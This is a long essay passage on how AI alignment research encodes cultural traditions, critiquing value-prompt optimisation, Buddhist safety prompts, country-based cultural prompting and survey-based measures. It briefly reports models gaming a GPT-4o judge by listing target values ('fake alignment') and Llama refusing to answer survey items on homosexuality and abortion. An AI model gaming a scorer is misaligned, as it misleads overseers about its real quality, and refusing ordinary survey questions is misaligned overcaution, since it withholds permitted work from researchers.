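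A good answer therefore shows each value clearly, while the subtracted term penalises repeating the whole list. Because these terms cannot be calculated exactly, the researchers estimate them. For the first four, another model, GPT-4o-mini, scores the answer on each value. For the last, the researchers measure how closely the answer copies a reference text about the values.

In each round of the search, the program collects answers to 50 requests and keeps the ten best for each. A model then writes new instructions, and the program keeps the instruction most likely to produce answers like those. Ten rounds with GPT-3.5-Turbo cost about $250.

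GPT-4o then judged the results on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction naming the four values | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.29 | 3.16 | 3.47 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 3.44 | 3.84 | 3.79 |

The optimised instruction beat every other method on GPT-3.5-Turbo. On Llama, a handwritten instruction with examples did slightly better (3.53), and on Gemini, naming the values was enough. All three models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than what the judge was scoring.

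Jiang and colleagues found that an answer could score well just by mentioning the values. Asked to complete the sentence "When my interactions are compassionate...", one model wrote that they uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and scored 7 for tradition. A more natural answer about empathy and respect scored 3. The researchers call this "fake alignment" and reduce the score of any answer that has little to do with the request. Three human judges later agreed closely with GPT-4o, but they too rated the answers on the four values. The experiment shows that a program can get a model to express these values, but nobody checked whether a Confucian would recognise the answers.

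### What the four values leave out

Jiang and colleagues derive their list from the Five Constants, the virtues that Confucian scholars have listed since the Han dynasty. They match *ren* (humaneness) with benevolence, *yi* (rightness) with conformity, *li* (ritual) with tradition, and *zhi* (wisdom) and *xin* (trustworthiness) together with security.

The match between *yi* and conformity is the most doubtful. Jiang and colleagues write that *yi* is more than following rules and requires a balanced understanding of the situation. Yet they equate it with a value that Schwartz defines as restraining impulses that might upset others or violate social norms. Mencius says the man at the river must take his sister-in-law by the hand, even though doing so violates a social norm. A judge who scored him for conformity would mark him down for it.

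Remonstrance also scores poorly. Xunzi's good son refuses an order that would disgrace the family, so he loses marks for conformity and gains none elsewhere, unless the judge counts his refusal as benevolence. But benevolence is itself narrower than the virtue it replaces, because Schwartz limits it to people with whom one is in frequent contact, while the child about to fall into the well in Mencius's example could be a stranger's.

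The method uses examples, but they aren't exemplars in Olberding's sense. For each set of values, GPT-4o drafted answers to eight requests, and the researchers edited them until they scored well with GPT-4o-mini. In one of the "Confucian" answers, the speaker cites a duty to uphold societal norms and put the well-being of family and friends first, but doesn't describe anything Confucius or Shun did.

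An answer also scores higher if it expresses all four values at once. When Confucius told his timid student to act immediately on what he had learnt, he was encouraging him to rely less on his father and elder brother. Judged on its own, that advice would score badly for tradition and conformity, but it makes sense only alongside the opposite advice he gave the other student.

Gemini's optimised instructions are to resolve conflicts between values by minimising harm and maximising "the collective good", which is closer to Mozi than to Mencius. Those for another model, o4-mini, are a five-step protocol. Every answer must cite a law, principle or community norm, include a proverb, custom or story, and name two risks with a safeguard for each. If the home-care assistant followed this protocol when the old man asked it to keep quiet about his tablets, it would express sympathy, cite a privacy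 law, quote a proverb about families and propose two precautions. A customer might well take this for Confucian advice, mainly because it includes a proverb.

The West gets similar treatment. Jiang and colleagues represent modern liberalism by universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation, so it shares no values with their version of Confucianism. They keep hedonism while granting that it may be an oversimplification. In their sample "liberal" answer on whether legal gambling helps a local economy, the speaker praises casinos for offering "sensory enjoyment", though many liberals would rather regulate them.

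Jiang and colleagues were studying how to balance values and used the traditions only as test cases. Their program accepts any value that someone can state in words, so a designer could fill one gap by adding "tell your superiors frankly when they are wrong". Making room for disagreement would be harder. To handle two conflicting values, the researchers propose splitting each into a part it shares with the other and a part that conflicts, then choosing how much weight to give the conflicting parts. They expect a higher weight to produce compromises, and note that information about how the values disagree would be lost. Treating the views of Zhu Xi and Dai Zhen this way could produce a compromise that neither of them held.

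### Buddhist principles in a safety prompt

Other researchers have drawn four principles for AI from Buddhist contemplation. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning, and emptiness means holding every belief and goal lightly. Non-duality means recognising no fundamental separation between oneself and others, and boundless care means trying to relieve everyone's suffering. The researchers hope engineers will eventually build these into a model's design or training. As a first step, they put the principles in prompts for GPT-4o.

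The experiment used 100 harmful or risky requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. In the baseline condition, GPT-4o saw only the request. In the others, the prompt also included one or more principles and an instruction to consider them before answering. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score rose from 59.4 in the baseline to 71.6 with boundless care and 74.7 with all four principles. Emptiness, arguably the most distinctively Buddhist of the four, helped least. It raised the average to 64.7, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

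This test has no condition that separates the effect of the Buddhist content from that of a longer, more careful prompt. The combined prompt also includes instructions to consider what harm an answer might do, be honest about uncertainty and show compassion. The judge, again GPT-4o, scored answers on avoiding harm, admitting uncertainty and showing empathy, so the prompt contained some of the scoring criteria. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score. In one example, a man asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend leaving him. Even without added principles, the model refused and suggested an honest conversation. The contemplative answer added thoughts on impermanence and clinging, which may make it better advice but hardly safer.

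One prompt, which comes closer to a control, asked the model to list its biases, the possible harms and the limits of its knowledge before answering. The researchers class this as a structured form of emptiness and repeated that principle in the second half of the prompt, but the questions could come from a hospital's ethics checklist. The prompt averaged 68.9, about four points more than the plain emptiness prompt. This suggests that the questions raised the score more than the doctrine did, though the gap is small given how widely the scores varied.

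A proper control would keep the length and the questions but take its principles from, say, nursing ethics. Human judges would score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. The researchers also report a very large rise in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. That rise is less surprising because their prompt includes a non-duality principle instructing the model to avoid adversarial behaviour.

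The principles also simplify Buddhism. They reduce the argument from interdependence, which is the basis for emptiness, to advice about keeping an open mind, and they include non-duality, which many Theravada Buddhists reject. The researchers acknowledge that their selection is narrow and want to add Daoist, Sufi, Indigenous and other ideas.

### Answering as a citizen of somewhere

Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer as a member of a culture or according to the values of a tradition. Researchers usually name a country. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, puts the sentence "You are a citizen of United States of America (USA)" before a survey question about happiness. Researchers can then compare the model's answer with those of real Americans.

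There is some evidence that naming a country in the prompt brings models' answers closer to that country's national averages. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with survey results from six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance from the survey results for seven of the eight. GPT-4 came closest overall, followed by DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5 matched only the United States well, and Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large matched no country closely. The country prompts worked worse than expected for France. Even with these prompts, the models as a group remained closest to the United States.

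Changing the prompt language can also help. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that prompting in a country's language significantly improves the match with opinion there. But Naous and colleagues found that models, including some trained only on Arabic, fell back on Western references even when prompted in Arabic.

The measures used in these comparisons rest on essentialist assumptions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covers 20 countries, chosen partly because each has a major language that few other countries share. This makes the comparison tidier but favours places where country, language and culture seem to coincide. South Africa, which has many official languages, would fit this criterion poorly.

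The same evaluation uses Hofstede's questionnaire, which reduces a culture to 24 questions and six scores. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gives the formula for individualism:

35 × (*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35 × (*m*₉ − *m*₆) + a constant.

Each *m* is the average answer, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5, to a question about how much something matters in an ideal job: job security (*m*₄), time for one's personal life (*m*₁), having a job that family and friends respect (*m*₉) or interesting work (*m*₆). For that study, researchers had six models answer as Americans, as Chinese people or with no assigned nationality, in English and Chinese, and collected 20 sets of answers for each combination. If four of the 20 rated job security one point less important, *m*₄ would rise by 0.2 and the "culture" would score 7 points more individualist.

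The researchers also changed the wording from "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" to make sure the models would answer. The revised question requires a generalisation about a group, so a model that replies with a stereotype has done what the researchers asked.

### Whether the results survive a change of wording

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examines three assumptions behind such measurements: that a model's cultural position stays the same when only the presentation of a question changes, that its position on a few issues predicts its position on others, and that a prompt can reliably steer it towards a culture. Tests on five leading models found failures of all three. The second assumption repeats the claim of uniformity, since a few answers can represent a whole culture only if everything in that culture is consistent.

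Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability in more detail. They gave twelve models ten questions from a large international survey, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1, Mistral, three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, and AceGPT, which its makers designed for Arabic. For each model and question, they calculated

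noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*seed + *σ*prompt) / *σ*culture.

Here *σ*seed is the spread of answers when the same prompt is repeated, *σ*prompt is the spread across 30 wordings, and *σ*culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. When the ratio is above 1, the noise exceeds the difference that researchers want to interpret. This happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o.

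Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on a "cultural map" whose axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved Mistral by as much as 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries, but hardly moved one version of Qwen2.5. Two versions of Qwen2.5 that differ mainly in size were almost five units apart, so knowing that a model comes from China does little to predict its position. They couldn't place Llama at all because it refused to rate homosexuality or abortion.

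*σ*culture measures how much the models differ from one another, so if all twelve gave nearly the same answers, the ratio would be high even for a fairly steady model. A high ratio shows that researchers can't tell the models apart, but the models may still share a bias. Nguyen and Ahmad did find a shared bias, as all ten models they could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map when the wording was neutral. Tao and colleagues had similarly found that five GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

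Some of the 30 wordings also differed in meaning as well as style. One asked the model to answer as a world citizen, which might reasonably change what it says about national pride. None named a country, so the experiment measured a model's default position and is only indirect evidence about cultural prompting. Researchers who find that "You are a citizen of Thailand" works should still test "You grew up in Thailand" before concluding that the model has a Thai point of view.

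### A perfect average with nobody in it

Even a model that consistently matches a national average can portray the members of a group as more alike than they are, which researchers call flattening. Nguyen and Ahmad cite work by Abdurahman and colleagues, who found that language models standing in for human participants gave less varied answers than people do. They also cite Bisbee and colleagues, who showed that simulated answers can match a population's averages and still be unreliable for statistical analysis.

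The invented survey of Shanghai shows why comparing averages can't detect this. The average there was 56 out of 100, but 38% of people didn't want the assistant to tell the daughter. A model that answered 56 every time would match the average but imply that everybody in Shanghai wants the daughter told. Answers usually vary much more within countries than between them, so a model that gets only the averages right misses most of the variation.

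### A crude profile or the default

A manufacturer can reasonably reply that an assistant without the profile still has cultural defaults. If it leans towards American answers when unprompted, an old man in Durban gets an American's view of his daughter whether or not anyone intended it. *DiSCo* (2026) tests for such defaults using 393 questions about particular countries, with the country's name removed. One question, for example, asks what pre-school children typically eat. Each question has four options from four different cultures. Without the name, a model can't answer by recalling a fact, so its choice shows which culture it defaults to.

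Suppose people's views on some question follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The default assistant answers as if the user were at 30, and a crude national profile moves its answers to 65. This stereotype overshoots the average, but it is closer than the default to the views of everyone above 47.5, which is about 73% of people.

The other 27% get a worse assistant than before, and they are the people who already disagree with most of those around them. A profile that assumes families share everything could do real harm to an old man among them who wants to keep his medical affairs from his family. The defence is therefore stronger for low-stakes matters, such as what to suggest for breakfast, than for deciding who may read his log. It is also stronger when the user chose the profile and can turn it off. It supports national profiles more than philosophical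 ones, since nobody has shown that "Answer as a Confucian" brings a model closer to any actual group of people.

### Testing for disagreement

Testing whether a model can represent disagreement within a tradition could help settle this. The test would need separate parts for texts and for living people, because neither is evidence about the other.

For the texts, researchers could pick disputes with both sides on record, such as the one between Menkiti and Gyekye over whether community makes the person. They would describe the old man's case and ask the model how thinkers in that tradition would disagree about it. Specialists would check whether a real thinker has held each position, whether that thinker could accept the reasons given, and whether the model had made up a disagreement to seem balanced. Without knowing which prompt had produced which answer, they would compare answers to a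 prompt that only named the tradition, one that gave a short list of values, and an equally long one that named no tradition.

For living people, researchers would compare whole distributions of answers. If *p* is the share of people who choose an option and *q* the share of the model's answers that do, the distance is

*D* = ½ × (the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all the options).

Suppose 50% of the people surveyed want the assistant to tell the daughter, 30% want it to urge the old man to ring her himself, and 20% want it to keep his secret. A model that always chose "tell her" would give the most popular answer, but its *D* would be 50%. A model that split its answers 45%, 35% and 20% would have a *D* of 5%. The researchers should also ask the model what share of people holds each view, because Meister and colleagues found that language models describe a range of opinion more accurately than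 they simulate it.

A model could get a low *D* by varying its answers at random in the right proportions. So the researchers should also change the facts, telling both the people and the model that the drug prevents seizures instead of lowering cholesterol. The model's answers should then shift roughly as people's do, and they should stay the same when only the tone of the prompt changes. The manufacturer would have a good case for using a crude profile on questions of that kind if it lowered *D* under these conditions, compared with the default. A profile that brought only the average answer closer to people's would have replaced an American stereotype with a local one.

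## Ways of using a tradition without essentialising it

An author who recommends a tradition has to guard against stereotypes while writing, whereas researchers can test a language model for them after it is built. Authors have tried adding caveats, narrowing their claims, criticising their own traditions and working with people from other traditions, and committees have tried combining several traditions in one document. Each method helps counter some of the four claims that make up essentialising (uniformity, permanence, closed boundaries and causal power), but usually not the others.

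### Moving a caveat into the sentence

D'Ambrosio, who recommends classical Chinese philosophy to AI researchers as a remedy for abstraction, heavily qualifies his claims in footnotes. He grants that every generalisation he makes has counterexamples, that analytic philosophers may accuse him of attacking a straw man, and that Chinese philosophy closely resembles philosophies across Europe and America. He says in the main text that early Chinese thinkers tied emotions to surroundings, but in a note he cites a dissenter, Ji Kang, who argued in the third century that music need not express or cause any particular emotion. He also invites readers who dislike his picture of "Anglo-analytic philosophy" to replace the phrase with "some technical and mechanistic ways of approaching philosophical issues".

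Making this replacement is a good way to test his argument. His criticisms of particular schemes still hold, because Gans's daughter did make her brother drink too much water and the 37% rule doesn't specify what makes a good spouse. But his advice to look beyond analytic philosophy no longer follows. He now claims only that researchers won't learn to think less mechanistically from mechanistic philosophy, which is true almost by definition. That gives them no reason to avoid Jonathan Dancy, an analytic philosopher who denies that moral thought needs principles.

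His claims about China should be tested in the same way. He writes that hypothetical questions are all but absent from Chinese philosophy even today, and explains in a footnote that he often means philosophy written in China and in Chinese. Yet Mencius discusses hypothetical cases, including a drowning sister-in-law, a child about to fall into a well, and what Shun would do if his father killed a man. D'Ambrosio could say instead that such cases are rarer in the texts he discusses than in analytic journals. That is probably right, but it would not show that hypothetical reasoning is foreign to Chinese thought.

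These caveats make Chinese philosophy seem less uniform, but they do little to show that it changes, since D'Ambrosio still describes one way in which it "has always operated". His own account of the commentators gives a reason to doubt this. Chinese philosophers often presented new ideas as commentaries on old books, and he observes that they claimed to be less original than they were. In the third century, for example, Wang Bi's commentary turned the Daoist classic *Laozi* into a treatise on nothingness as the source of all things. Some of the tradition's apparent continuity therefore comes from philosophers presenting their changes as commentary.

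D'Ambrosio gives a diplomatic reason for studying Chinese thought: China and the United States lead the world in AI. This also brings in, without a caveat, the causal claim that Chinese thought shapes how Chinese officials act. A diplomat may well find the *Analects* useful when a Chinese official quotes it. But to explain his conduct by it, she would need evidence that he acts on it, and Han Fei might be a better guide to what he does.

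### Limits of region and language

An author can narrow a broad claim instead of apologising for it. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, Segun (2024) defines "African ethics" as principles that fairly represent the collectivist outlook of many sub-Saharan peoples. He relies on English-language texts from western, southern and eastern Africa, and leaves out francophone works. He denies that people of African descent share one outlook, and he criticised the "myth of unanimity" in an earlier article.

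These limits are more useful to a reader than a general warning about counterexamples. They exclude much of what Hountondji and Kagame wrote, for instance, so Segun's sources leave out an important critic of the idea that Africans share a philosophy. But a page later Segun says that relationships play a pivotal role in "all conceptions of African ethics", which the texts he selected cannot establish.

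Segun also anticipates the objection that people elsewhere value relationships too. He compares African relational ethics with American football, which is still a distinctively American style of football even though people play it in many countries. The comparison works against the charge of closed boundaries, because a style can spread and keep the name of the place it came from. It works less well against the charge of uniformity, because American football has an official rulebook and African ethics does not.

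Segun handles disagreement better when he describes two versions of relational ethics. Menkiti, Shutte and others value communal relationships as the way to become more fully a person, whereas Metz values them in themselves. Suppose a man phones a lonely neighbour every Sunday. On the version Segun attributes to Menkiti and Shutte, the call is right because it makes the caller more fully human, while for Metz it is right because it honours the neighbour's capacity for friendship. Segun says he prefers Metz's version and explains why, so his argument doesn't depend on Africans agreeing on one version.

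Segun has more trouble avoiding the assumption that a tradition is permanent. He argues that social media spread Western individualism among young Africans, many of whom he calls impressionable, and so endanger solidarity. He cites a survey in which younger Africans went online more than older ones, and research from the University of Utah linking social media to depression in young adults. Neither source shows that young Africans' values have changed. If a woman in Lagos decides that she owes her uncles less than her mother did, she may have got the idea from TikTok, from her church or from reading Gyekye. Segun's argument leaves little room for the possibility that she is revising an African ethic rather than losing it.

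Segun's strongest example does not depend on a theory of African values. In October 2020, Nigerians posted pictures of police abuses during protests, and Facebook's software flagged them as false and deleted them. Segun explains that Facebook had built the software to deal with disinformation after the 2016 American election. Its designers had failed to consider what was happening in Nigeria, and a protester could object to that regardless of her views on community.

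Other authors try to correct a narrow picture of a tradition by reading more widely. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) calls most discussions of Ubuntu and trust in the AI literature "somewhat superficial" and draws on African work from outside that literature. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns bioethicists against treating Ubuntu as Africa's only intellectual contribution. It points to African thinkers who start from movement and encounters with other people, a starting point nearly opposite to the idea of a closed tradition.

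*Whose responsibility?*, a review of work on responsible AI, lists Ujamaa and Umunna beside Ubuntu among the values that scholars find missing from global frameworks. Adding values to the list helps only if readers learn what they mean. The review describes Ujamaa as a socialist ideology of cooperative economics. Ujamaa was also the policy of Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, whose government moved millions of people into planned villages in the 1970s, many of them by force. A designer who borrows from Ujamaa has to say which part of it she means.

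### Criticism from inside a tradition

In *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics* (2025), Modestha Mensah and Aimee van Wynsberghe use Ubuntu while criticising it. According to Afrika Techno Policy, they argue that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can marginalise women, so Ubuntu has to change if it is to guide AI. They point out that the mines that supply materials for computer hardware, and the dumps where the hardware ends up, often displace or harm women who farm and care for relatives. A local leader could ask these women to accept a mine for the sake of harmony. Mensah and van Wynsberghe want people to ask who bears the burdens of AI, who owes those people repair, and how power is divided between men and women.

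African feminists had already developed theories of this kind. *Understanding perceived access barriers to contraception through an African feminist lens*, a study in Uganda, mentions several, including Ogundipe-Leslie's stiwanism (from "Social Transformations Including Women in Africa") and Nnaemeka's negofeminism, a feminism of negotiation. It says that African feminism is not opposed to African culture, but that nobody may keep that culture unchanged to men's advantage. This directly rejects treating culture as permanent. But the same sentence makes a sweeping claim about several hundred million people, that most African men want their culture kept unchanged in this way.

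The criticism could change the design of the home-care assistant. A designer who has read that African families look after their elderly might have the assistant report every missed tablet to "the family". In practice, the messages may all go to one daughter, who gives up her evenings while her brothers do not help. A feminist who draws on Ubuntu could accept that the old man's relatives owe him care and still ask why his sons do not get the messages.

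Internal critics are strong evidence that a tradition is not uniform, because each criticism is a disagreement within it. But these critics can still overgeneralise. Mensah and van Wynsberghe describe environmental harm as a breach in a spiritual order that joins nature with ancestors, deities and future generations. Many African Christians and Muslims would explain differently why poisoning a river is wrong, so the claim needs a limit like Segun's. Afrika Techno Policy also argues that the proposal gives too little detail on how institutions would put these ideas into practice.

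Outsiders can also misuse internal critics by treating them as spokespeople for a whole tradition. The University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025) describes a webinar in which Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa refused to treat Africa only as a place where AI does harm or is used. They presented African feminist thought as a source of criticism and of other political possibilities. An organiser who then invited the same two speakers every year to give "the African view" would be making this mistake.

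### Making an ethics together

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, complains that universalists treat culture as a problem to overcome and relativists treat it as one to leave alone. He thinks ethical values often arise when cultures meet. For example, people might combine distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity into an idea of fairness that none of the three contained before. He rejects the idea that cultures are permanent or have closed boundaries, saying that they learn, forget, adapt and mix.

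To show that this is already happening, Younas uses Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 sets of AI guidelines. He reads its keywords as converging on ten themes, such as fairness, privacy, sustainability and human dignity. But officials in different countries may have met the same problems separately, or they may have copied the same early document. Younas notes that many guidelines cite or echo one another, which is evidence of copying rather than separate invention. If most of the copying runs from richer countries to poorer ones, the same evidence supports Goffi's complaint about Western dominance.

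Drafts would provide better evidence. A researcher could look for wording that appeared only after the two sides had argued, then say who came up with the new idea and whether both sides contributed to it.

Younas again treats traditions as uniform in his other case. He argues that the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is far from universal, because many traditions tell of powerful beings who arrive without threatening humanity's existence. He gives Muslims, Confucians and Indigenous peoples only a few sentences each. One of his Islamic figures is the Dajjal, a deceiver whom many Muslims fear so much that they pray for protection from him. People can dread an event even if they believe God has planned it, so it would not be enough for Younas to reply that the Dajjal is part of a divine plan. He also mentions the dinosaurs as powerful animals that came and went without a moral apocalypse,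 but this example is less comforting if humans are the ones who die out, as the dinosaurs did.

Younas calls his ideal a mosaic in which each tradition keeps its own character. The image suits his theory badly because it implies that each tradition is uniform and sharply separated from the others, as tiles are.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*, which Jason Edward Lewis edited in 2020, is a better example of joint work. It came out of 2019 workshops in Hawaiʻi with participants from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. They agreed on a short set of guidelines, for instance that designers should begin with a particular community and respect its control over its own data. They kept the rest of the paper as separate essays, artworks, poems and descriptions of prototypes under their makers' names. In one essay, the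 Lakota artist Suzanne Kite uses the building of a sweat lodge as a model for how to build a computing device ethically.

This form makes it hard to mistake one contributor's views for those of a whole people. If another Lakota artist thinks Kite has misunderstood the sweat lodge, he knows whom to argue with and about what. But a manufacturer looking for "the Indigenous specification" won't find one. The shared guidelines are general enough for many non-Indigenous designers to accept, and most of what is distinctive is in the separate contributions. The manufacturer would have to choose a community, ask it what it wants, and expect another community to answer differently.

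### Anthropologists on their own mistakes

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, uses seven concepts from anthropology to criticise how AI developers think about human values. She admits that anthropologists developed the field's most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administrators. Anthropologists took meanings out of context, imposed outsiders' categories and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one, and she thinks AI developers are now making many of the same mistakes.

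Her most useful concept is thick description, an account of what an action means to the people involved. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a twitch and a wink can be the same movement of the eyelid. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later applied the idea to cockfights in Bali, where men sometimes bet large sums at even odds on the plainly weaker bird to show loyalty to their allies and save face. A machine that inferred the men's values from their bets would miss these motives and treat the bets as bad gambling.

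A thick description of a practice can still essentialise the people who take part in it. In 1986 the anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano objected that Geertz tells readers what "the Balinese" experience at a cockfight without presenting any particular Balinese who experienced it. Geertz had interpreted what the betting meant, but he wrote as though it meant the same thing to everyone.

Admitting a discipline's past faults doesn't keep them out of new work. Schmer-Galunder says that most societies in history have held relational ideas of the person, and covers "Indigenous American traditions" in half a sentence. She attributes an idea of "fractal personhood" to the Araweté of the Brazilian Amazon, but the chapter she cites for it comes from a book about Melanesia, so readers can't tell whose idea it is.

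She also compares people who confide in chatbots to members of a "cargo cult", the usual name for Melanesian islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope of bringing back wartime supply planes. Lamont Lindstrom, whose book she cites, examined how colonists and later Western writers popularised the phrase, and argued that cargo-cult stories reveal a good deal about Western desires. Schmer-Galunder uses the phrase without questioning it. Her point is that a chatbot can produce the words "I love you" when nobody is there to love anyone, and she could have made it without mentioning the islanders.

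### Starting from a problem

Some philosophers suspect that comparison itself leads to essentialising. To compare Chinese with Western philosophy, one first has to say what each is, and then one naturally looks for contrasts. In *Comparative Philosophy without Borders*, Arindam Chakrabarti and Ralph Weber propose that philosophers use ideas from anywhere to work on a problem, until nobody needs the label "comparative". Philosophers who work this way sometimes call their approach transcultural or postcomparative philosophy.

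Jana Rošker, who edited the journal issue containing D'Ambrosio's article (*Humanism, Post-humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective*), takes a similar approach to human rights. She thinks they can no longer rest on the Enlightenment's isolated, self-sufficient individual, and wants to revise their basis through exchange with related ideas from outside Europe. She insists that the revised rights must still protect the loneliest political prisoner. She therefore tests the new idea by whether it does what people need rights to do, and it can pass without being European or Chinese.

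A designer could treat the case of the old man's tablets in the same way. She needs to decide when an assistant may break a confidence to protect the person who asked for it. She takes from Mencius the question of whether breaking the rule would save him, and from Metz the requirement to try acting with him before acting behind his back. Gilligan's Amy suggests that "tell" and "keep quiet" may not be the only choices, and a Kantian adds that the assistant must not lie in the meantime. The designer then tests the combination on cases involving a confused man, a clear-headed man and a daughter who bullies her father. She can do this without believing any of the four claims, because she never says what Chinese, African or Western ethics is as a whole.

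Her statement of the problem is still open to dispute. By calling the old man's request a "confidence", she assumes that the information is his to share or withhold. Someone who thinks privacy belongs to the household would describe the case as a father hiding something from his family. She should let people who disagree about privacy restate the problem before she looks for ideas. She may also lose something when she takes an idea out of its original context. Mencius expected the person at the river to have practised the ritual rules for years, and so to know how serious it was to break one. An assistant has had no such training, and its designer has to say what takes its place.

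### Who took part and who chose them

Institutions must also work out who may speak for a tradition as well as what it contains. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that develops technical standards, discusses Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics in a chapter of its 2019 report *Ethically Aligned Design*. The chapter criticises the dominance of Western ethics in machine design. It also repeats a popular claim linking Shinto to Japan's enthusiasm for robots, though the survey evidence gives this link little support.

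Volunteers wrote the report, and the IEEE published earlier drafts for comment. This process is open, but it favours people with spare time, good English and an interest in engineering standards. Few Shinto priests or Japanese factory workers fit that description. The workers might have told the committee that they got on with robots because their jobs were safe.

UNESCO consulted more widely on its 2021 Recommendation. Its director-general appointed 24 experts to write a draft, the organisation held regional meetings and an online consultation, and government representatives then negotiated the final text. Younas credits the Recommendation with supporting reflection and dialogue between traditions. One drafter says that a passage in it covers Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism, but the passage doesn't name any of them. This keeps it from misrepresenting Buddhist doctrine, but also means that a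 Buddhist reader can't tell it is supposed to represent her.

Governments also have little reason to send their own critics to a negotiation, and a company that invites "community leaders" may get people who agree with one another. *Whose responsibility?* connects the absence of African values with who sets the standards and who gets consulted. One delegate per tradition would end the absence without revealing much about disagreement. Suppose 30% of a community reject its best-known doctrine. If organisers picked *n* members at random, the chance of hearing from none of the dissenters would be

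0.7ⁿ,

which is 70% for one delegate, 17% for five and 6% for eight. Organisers seldom pick at random, and prominent members may be likelier than others to defend the doctrine, so the true chance could easily be higher.

An institution can reduce this problem with little effort by publishing who took part, who chose them and where they disagreed. For example, a committee could write "three of our eight Buddhist advisers rejected this paragraph, for the following reasons", which would tell engineers about a disagreement among Buddhists that a paragraph about harmony leaves out.

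### Repairing a sentence

A marketing department might write, "Eastern ethics is relational, so Asian users want relational AI." This sentence contains at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| There is such a thing as Eastern ethics. | Doctrines that Confucians, Hindus, Buddhists and Muslims across Asia share and most people elsewhere don't |
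| It is relational. | A fair sample of texts, including Mohist and Legalist ones, and a record of how their authors decide cases |
| People in Asia reason in this way. | Surveys that change who is related to whom and keep the other facts the same |
| They do so because of the tradition. | Comparisons between otherwise similar people who did and didn't grow up with it |
| They want machines to reason in this way too. | Users' choices between working versions |

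The writer should give up the claim about Eastern ethics, because Sen's objections to "Asian values" apply to it too. She can keep a version of the claim about texts if she names the texts. She doesn't need the causal claim, since a company can sell people what they want without knowing why they want it.

The claim about machines is the easiest to overlook. People with a strongly relational ethics might prefer a less relational assistant. For example, a woman may want a machine to stay out of her father's care because she believes that looking after him is a daughter's duty. This is partly why Liu left filial piety out of her rules for robots. "Relational AI" could mean an assistant that considers who is asking, one that reports to the whole family, or one that behaves like a friend, and a customer might like one and hate the other two.

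With no survey, the writer can say only this: "The *Analects* and the *Mencius* often judge conduct by people's roles. We don't yet know whether our customers in Shanghai want a home-care assistant to do the same." To find out, the company could let 600 randomly chosen people over 65 in Shanghai try two versions for a month each. One version would give the same answer to anyone who asked about missed tablets, and the other would first consider who was asking. Suppose 58% preferred the second. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, would be

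1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 600), or about 4 percentage points.

She could then write, "Of 600 people over 65 in Shanghai who tried both versions, 58% preferred the assistant that considers who is asking." If the engineers got the idea for that version from Mencius, she can add that too. To claim that the preference is distinctive of Shanghai, she would have to run the same trial in Copenhagen. The company should also keep selling the other version to the 42% who didn't choose the one that considers who is asking.
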